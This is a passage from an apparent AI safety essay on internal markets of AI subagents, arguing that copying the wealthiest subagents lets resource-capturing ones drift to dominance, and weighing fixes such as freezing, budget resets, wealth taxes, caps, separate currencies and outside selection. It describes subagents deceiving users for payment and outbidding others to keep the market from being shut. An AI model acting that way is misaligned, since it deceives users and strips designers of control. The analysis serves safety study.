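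An internal market falls between their two cases. Its designer writes the rule for copying subagents, but nobody chooses which individual subagents are copied. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classifies the evolution of prompts as domestication because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. That description fits a market in which subagents earn most of their income from a fixed test. It is less accurate when they earn most of it from one another, because their own payments then determine which of them the system copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* expects people to decide, at least at first, which AI systems receive compute and therefore which lineages grow. The designer of an internal market leaves much of that decision to the market from the start.

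Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a process between natural selection and deliberate breeding, in which breeders favor certain animals without planning the breed that results. The token market run by Pilgrim and colleagues resembles this, since accuracy collapsed even though the payment rule didn't refer to it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeding can go wrong when breeders don't understand the mechanism of inheritance, and mention potato varieties that turned poisonous.

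They also argue that some predictions of deceptive AI are circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its motives from the people selecting it. This is a serious objection to predictions of scheming AIs, but it doesn't apply to the drift argument, because a subagent that the market overpays will multiply whatever its motives.

Boudry and Friederich's general point is sound, since selection favors whatever the selectors reward. The danger in an internal market is that the designer gradually stops being the selector. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that risk assessors check whether the system around a model contains an evolutionary process. A market that copies its richest subagents contains such a process, even if the language model they share has passed every safety test.

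### Freezing the market, resetting budgets and capping wealth

The simplest precaution is to stop the market after training, as Economy of Minds does when it switches off payments during tests. If no subagent gains wealth or reproduces, selection stops. But freezing the market preserves any capture that has already happened. In the growth model, a market frozen after 50 rounds would leave the capturing subagents with 4% of the wealth. A long-lived system would also need more training to adapt to new work, and after four training periods of 50 rounds the capturing subagents would hold 74% of the wealth, the same as after 200 consecutive rounds. The designer could restart each time from an early saved version, but the system would then lose everything it had learned since.

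The system could also reset every subagent's budget to the same amount at regular intervals. If capturing subagents always made up 1% of the population and the system reset budgets every 50 rounds, their share of the wealth would never exceed about 4%. But a reset doesn't help if they have already spent their gains on copies of themselves. It also erases useful information, because a subagent's wealth reflects how reliable it has been. And a subagent that knows a reset is coming loses nothing by spending all its money first, so bids just before a reset are a poor guide to how much subagents value what they bid on.

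A regular tax would be less disruptive. The system can take the same percentage of every subagent's wealth each round and divide the proceeds equally among all of them. Without the equal division, the tax would leave their shares of wealth unchanged. If the subagents that capture resources remain 1% of the population, a 5% tax each round holds their share of wealth to about 2%, while a 2% tax lets it rise to about 30%. The tax takes the most from the richest subagents, however they became rich, so it also slows the growth of the most useful ones.

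A cap on wealth would prevent any single subagent from dominating, which is the condition Hendrycks sets for the Leviathan. But a subagent could stay under the cap by dividing its money among copies of itself. The designer could record the subagents' ancestry and cap the total wealth of each family of copies, but unrelated subagents could still form a cartel. A low cap would also damage the auctions. If no subagent can hold more than 6 units, two that value a task at 10 and 7 will both bid 6, and the bids won't show which would use it better.

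### Walling off the economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes partly separating markets of AI agents from the human economy, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange. The separation is meant to keep a sudden failure among fast-trading agents from spreading. The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a stock market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. The owner of an internal market could decide how separate to make it, but no single party can decide this for the economy the paper discusses, because its agents have many different owners.

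If internal money can't pay for outside computers, a subagent that captures resources can take over at most the system's own budget. But this separation from the outside economy doesn't prevent drift within the system, and it can't be complete. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a fully sealed economy would be useless. An internal market needs outside rewards and has to deliver its answers to someone, so a subagent can still earn money by deceiving users.

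### Planning instead of trading

A sufficiently capable system might not need a market. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the idealized conditions under which a market reaches the best allocation would also let a planner calculate it directly. Soviet planners lacked the computing power to do this for a whole economy, but computers are far more powerful now. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to blind evolution when it could redesign itself deliberately. If they are right, drift is most likely in systems that can find flaws in their rules but can't yet plan well for all their parts.

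Central planning would remove the compounding of wealth, but the planner would still have to judge its subagents' work and could assign the wrong values to outcomes. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is why fast internal methods need a slower check from outside. A company, for example, can plan however it likes and measure success by its number of daily users, but it eventually goes bankrupt if it doesn't make a profit.

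AI researchers have used the same arrangement. In a 2018 experiment by Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned quickly from points scored during play, which are only a rough guide to winning. A slower process replaced weak agents with altered copies of those that won matches and adjusted how much each agent valued different kinds of points.

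A designer could apply this to internal markets by running several complete economies and copying the ones that earned the most from outside. An economy full of subagents that capture resources would earn less and disappear, much as a poor list of rules did in Grefenstette's RUDI. The human body is an encouraging precedent, because its trillions of cells cooperate for decades and a cell rarely multiplies at the body's expense, although a genetic program coordinates them rather than an internal market.

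But evolution tested that program on an immense number of bodies, while a single long-lived AI has only one history. Outside checks can also be slow, as with the retailer Sears, which took decades to fail. If the outside measure is wrong, this method has the same weakness as all the others, because the designer would copy the economy that was best at exploiting the measure's flaws.

A system that intended to replace its market with a planner would also have to do so before wealthy subagents could prevent it. If it auctioned that decision too, the subagents with 74% of the wealth could outbid the rest to keep the market open, so the power to close the market would have to stay outside it.
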